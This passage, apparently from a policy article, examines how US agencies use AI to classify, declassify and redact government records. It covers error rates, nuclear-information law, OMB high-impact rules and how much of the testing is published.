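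ACME deals with an earlier stage than State's classifier does. In an *original* classification decision, an authorized official determines for the first time that information needs protection. People who later write about that information copy the official's marking. According to the memo, if the pilot succeeds, ACME will become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for all original decisions.

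That phrase could describe software that makes the decisions or a database that records what officials have decided. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) notes that the responsibility has historically belonged to specially designated officials. Under Executive Order 13526, only the president, the vice president, agency heads and the officials they designate can originally classify information. The database reading therefore fits the existing rules better, though the tools could draft decisions for an official to sign.

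Even as a database, ACME would change the way errors spread. If one entry wrongly listed a radar's range as unclassified and staff wrote 400 documents relying on it, a sample of the documents could turn up several errors with a single cause, and correcting the entry would stop new ones. But a sample of the database's entries would probably miss the faulty entry, because it is only one among thousands. The Pentagon would need to sample both, and to check the most frequently used entries with particular care.

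The current system is also risky. In August, the Air Force told potential suppliers that the hundreds of officials with authority to classify rely on outdated programs, which lead to frequent mistakes and overclassification. It also said the department's backlog of paper records was about 140 million pages. State's entire review program can handle at most eight million pages a year, and at that rate the backlog would take more than 17 years to read.

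Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that automation could reduce mislabeling. He expects most information isn't sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much, but warned that AI could produce errors faster and that people might not catch them before the information reached an ally with weaker security. As with State's cables, accuracy matters most for the few sensitive items, here those that could reveal a weapon's weakness or a plan.

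The Pentagon doesn't appear to have announced what error rate the pilot must achieve, and it didn't immediately tell Lawrence which AI models it would use. If human decisions have high error rates, a fair test would have ACME and several officials classify the same information separately, then have other experts judge the disagreements without knowing the source of each decision. If ACME were compared only with past markings, it would score well for repeating the overclassification it is meant to fix.

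### The law on nuclear information

A 1998 US law limits when agencies can release records that no one has read. When declassifying old records, agencies must check them page by page for Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data, the two categories of nuclear secrets, unless the records are highly unlikely to contain either. Restricted Data falls under the Atomic Energy Act rather than the executive order, so State has no power to declassify it.

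The law doesn't define "highly unlikely" numerically, and whether a secret is highly unlikely depends on whether one considers a page, a box or a whole collection. According to the Department of Energy's 2007 report, 1,193 of about four million pages contained nuclear secrets, or one page in 3,400. Most people would call that highly unlikely for any particular page. But if such pages were spread evenly, a box of 1,000 pages would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one, and the collection as a whole certainly contained some.

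A low prediction score doesn't show that a cable is free of nuclear secrets. State's classifier learned to separate cables that reviewers exempted from cables they declassified, and most of the exemptions had nothing to do with weapons. Nuclear secrets are so rare that the classifier could miss all of them and still have an error rate of 0.5% across all exemptions. An agency could first make the legal determination for certain kinds of record, such as routine visa correspondence, and let the classifier release only those without a page-by-page check. People would need to review the rest page by page.

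### The White House rules for high-impact AI

The White House budget office, OMB, issued rules for federal agencies' use of AI in 2025. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects on the public, and arrange an independent review before an official accepts the remaining risk. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) lists further duties, including monitoring for harm, training staff, providing a way to appeal, and adding safeguards that limit the damage if the system fails. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply.

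DHS lists a FOIA redaction tool, which was still awaiting deployment, as not high-impact, so these duties don't apply to it. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* similarly includes redaction tools among the FBI's low-impact uses.

Under OMB's memo, AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so the fact that an employee makes the final decision is not enough to justify such a rating. Just Security found that in an earlier inventory, DHS seemed to treat many tools as having no impact on rights if a person reviewed their output. Just Security also points out that "a principal basis" only has to be an important factor, not the main one.

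A redaction tool's rating should therefore depend on how much its suggestions influence the final result. FOIA gives people a legal right to records, so a decision to withhold them has a legal effect. An agency can measure the influence by giving analysts similar pages with and without suggestions. In the British experiment on document review, participants made every decision themselves, but the predictions clearly changed what they decided. "Not high-impact" will be difficult to defend if DHS analysts respond similarly, but reasonable if their redactions are nearly the same without the software.

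On this test, State's classifier has even more influence than a redaction tool, because its score is the only basis for releasing cables that no person reviews. The part of the definition about effects on rights or safety is harder to apply. Releasing a report on fish prices affects neither, but releasing one that names a source could get someone killed. The memo doesn't specify whether an agency should judge a system by its ordinary decisions or its rare worst ones.

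The memo exempts a pilot from the minimum requirements if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, although the agency should still follow the requirements where practicable. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. The officer has to recertify each waiver every year and report it to OMB within 30 days.

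A broad definition of "pilot" could exempt a system for years. State was still calling its classifier a pilot in March 2025, after using it to review two years' worth of cables. HHS also calls its system a pilot. It isn't known whether either department has relied on the exemption. A clearer example, outside document review, comes from DHS. In the July 2026 inventory, Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate analysis tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to pilot status and removed the entries about its safeguards.

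Canada's federal directive on automated decision-making sorts systems into four levels by how much their decisions affect people and how easily the effects can be undone, rather than by how much of the work the software does. Software may decide by itself at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Departments must publish the assessment that determines the level.

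The directive exempts national security systems, so it may not apply to declassification. Under its approach, though, the fact that a wrongful release is almost impossible to reverse would be a reason to require a person for every release. State could reply that the typical release harms nobody, and that the level should reflect a decision's usual effect. The Canadian test gives an agency less reason than the American one to argue that a human signature makes a system harmless.

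### Who approves an error rate

None of these rules sets a maximum error rate. OMB tells agencies to let trained, accountable officials accept the risks of AI "at the lowest appropriate level". In a FOIA or declassification office, that could be the manager who also has to reduce the backlog. A looser threshold would help that manager reduce the backlog but let through more errors, which few people would see. OMB's independent review helps guard against this, but only for systems that the agency rates as high-impact.

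The State Department's team aimed for an error rate of about 1% in testing, but the department's published accounts don't appear to name an official who approved that rate or explain why it was acceptable. In a lawsuit, the other side can object to a proposed check and a judge can order a stricter one, as in the Broiler Chicken case. Nobody plays that role in declassification. The people a wrongful release would harm don't know their names are in the files, and the historians who want more releases have little reason to ask for a stricter threshold.

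An official can also approve a rate such as 1% without realizing what it implies. The choice would be harder to overlook if the approval stated the expected number of wrongful releases and the number of human reviews a stricter limit would require.

### What outsiders can see

State has published far more than the other agencies, including sample sizes, agreement rates and the thresholds for its first run on the 1998 cables. Readers can recalculate its figures and find discrepancies. HHS has published enough to show how fast its software works, but not how well. For DHS, outsiders have to rely mostly on the public inventory of AI tools that OMB requires each year.

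An inventory entry is a poor substitute for test results, because it shows how an agency rates a tool, and the agency can change that rating. When an agency decides that an AI use presumed to be high-impact isn't, OMB requires it to publish a summary of the decision and the reasons, as far as other laws and policies permit. FedScoop found that DHS's July 2026 update followed this rule unevenly. The department explained why it had downgraded a database of visa applicants. But CBP gave no reason for downgrading a tool that travelers use to confirm their identity, and it erased the risk-management information that had been in the January version. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, complained that the decision needing the most explanation came with the least. The update was also about three months late.

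The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to publish an inventory, so ACME's test results may stay secret even if ACME becomes the reference for the whole department.

Anyone can request the missing figures under FOIA, but the agency can redact those as well. FedScoop asked CBP for the model cards of two border security systems, one that flags passports that may need a closer look and one that detects goods. A model card describes how an AI system works and how well it performs. CBP released the cards with heavy redactions.

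CBP has a plausible reason for some of that secrecy, since a smuggler who knew what score triggers an inspection could change a shipment to stay below it. That reason gives little support to secrecy about document review, because the diplomats who wrote the 1998 cables can't go back and reword them to get past a classifier. A foreign intelligence service might learn from a published error rate that the releases contain secrets, but it could assume that anyway, and it couldn't use the rate to work out which cables to read. A list of the classifier's highest-weighted words would be more useful to it, since the list could reveal which subjects State protects. An agency could withhold that list and still publish its thresholds, sample sizes, the number of errors found and whether the checks were blind.
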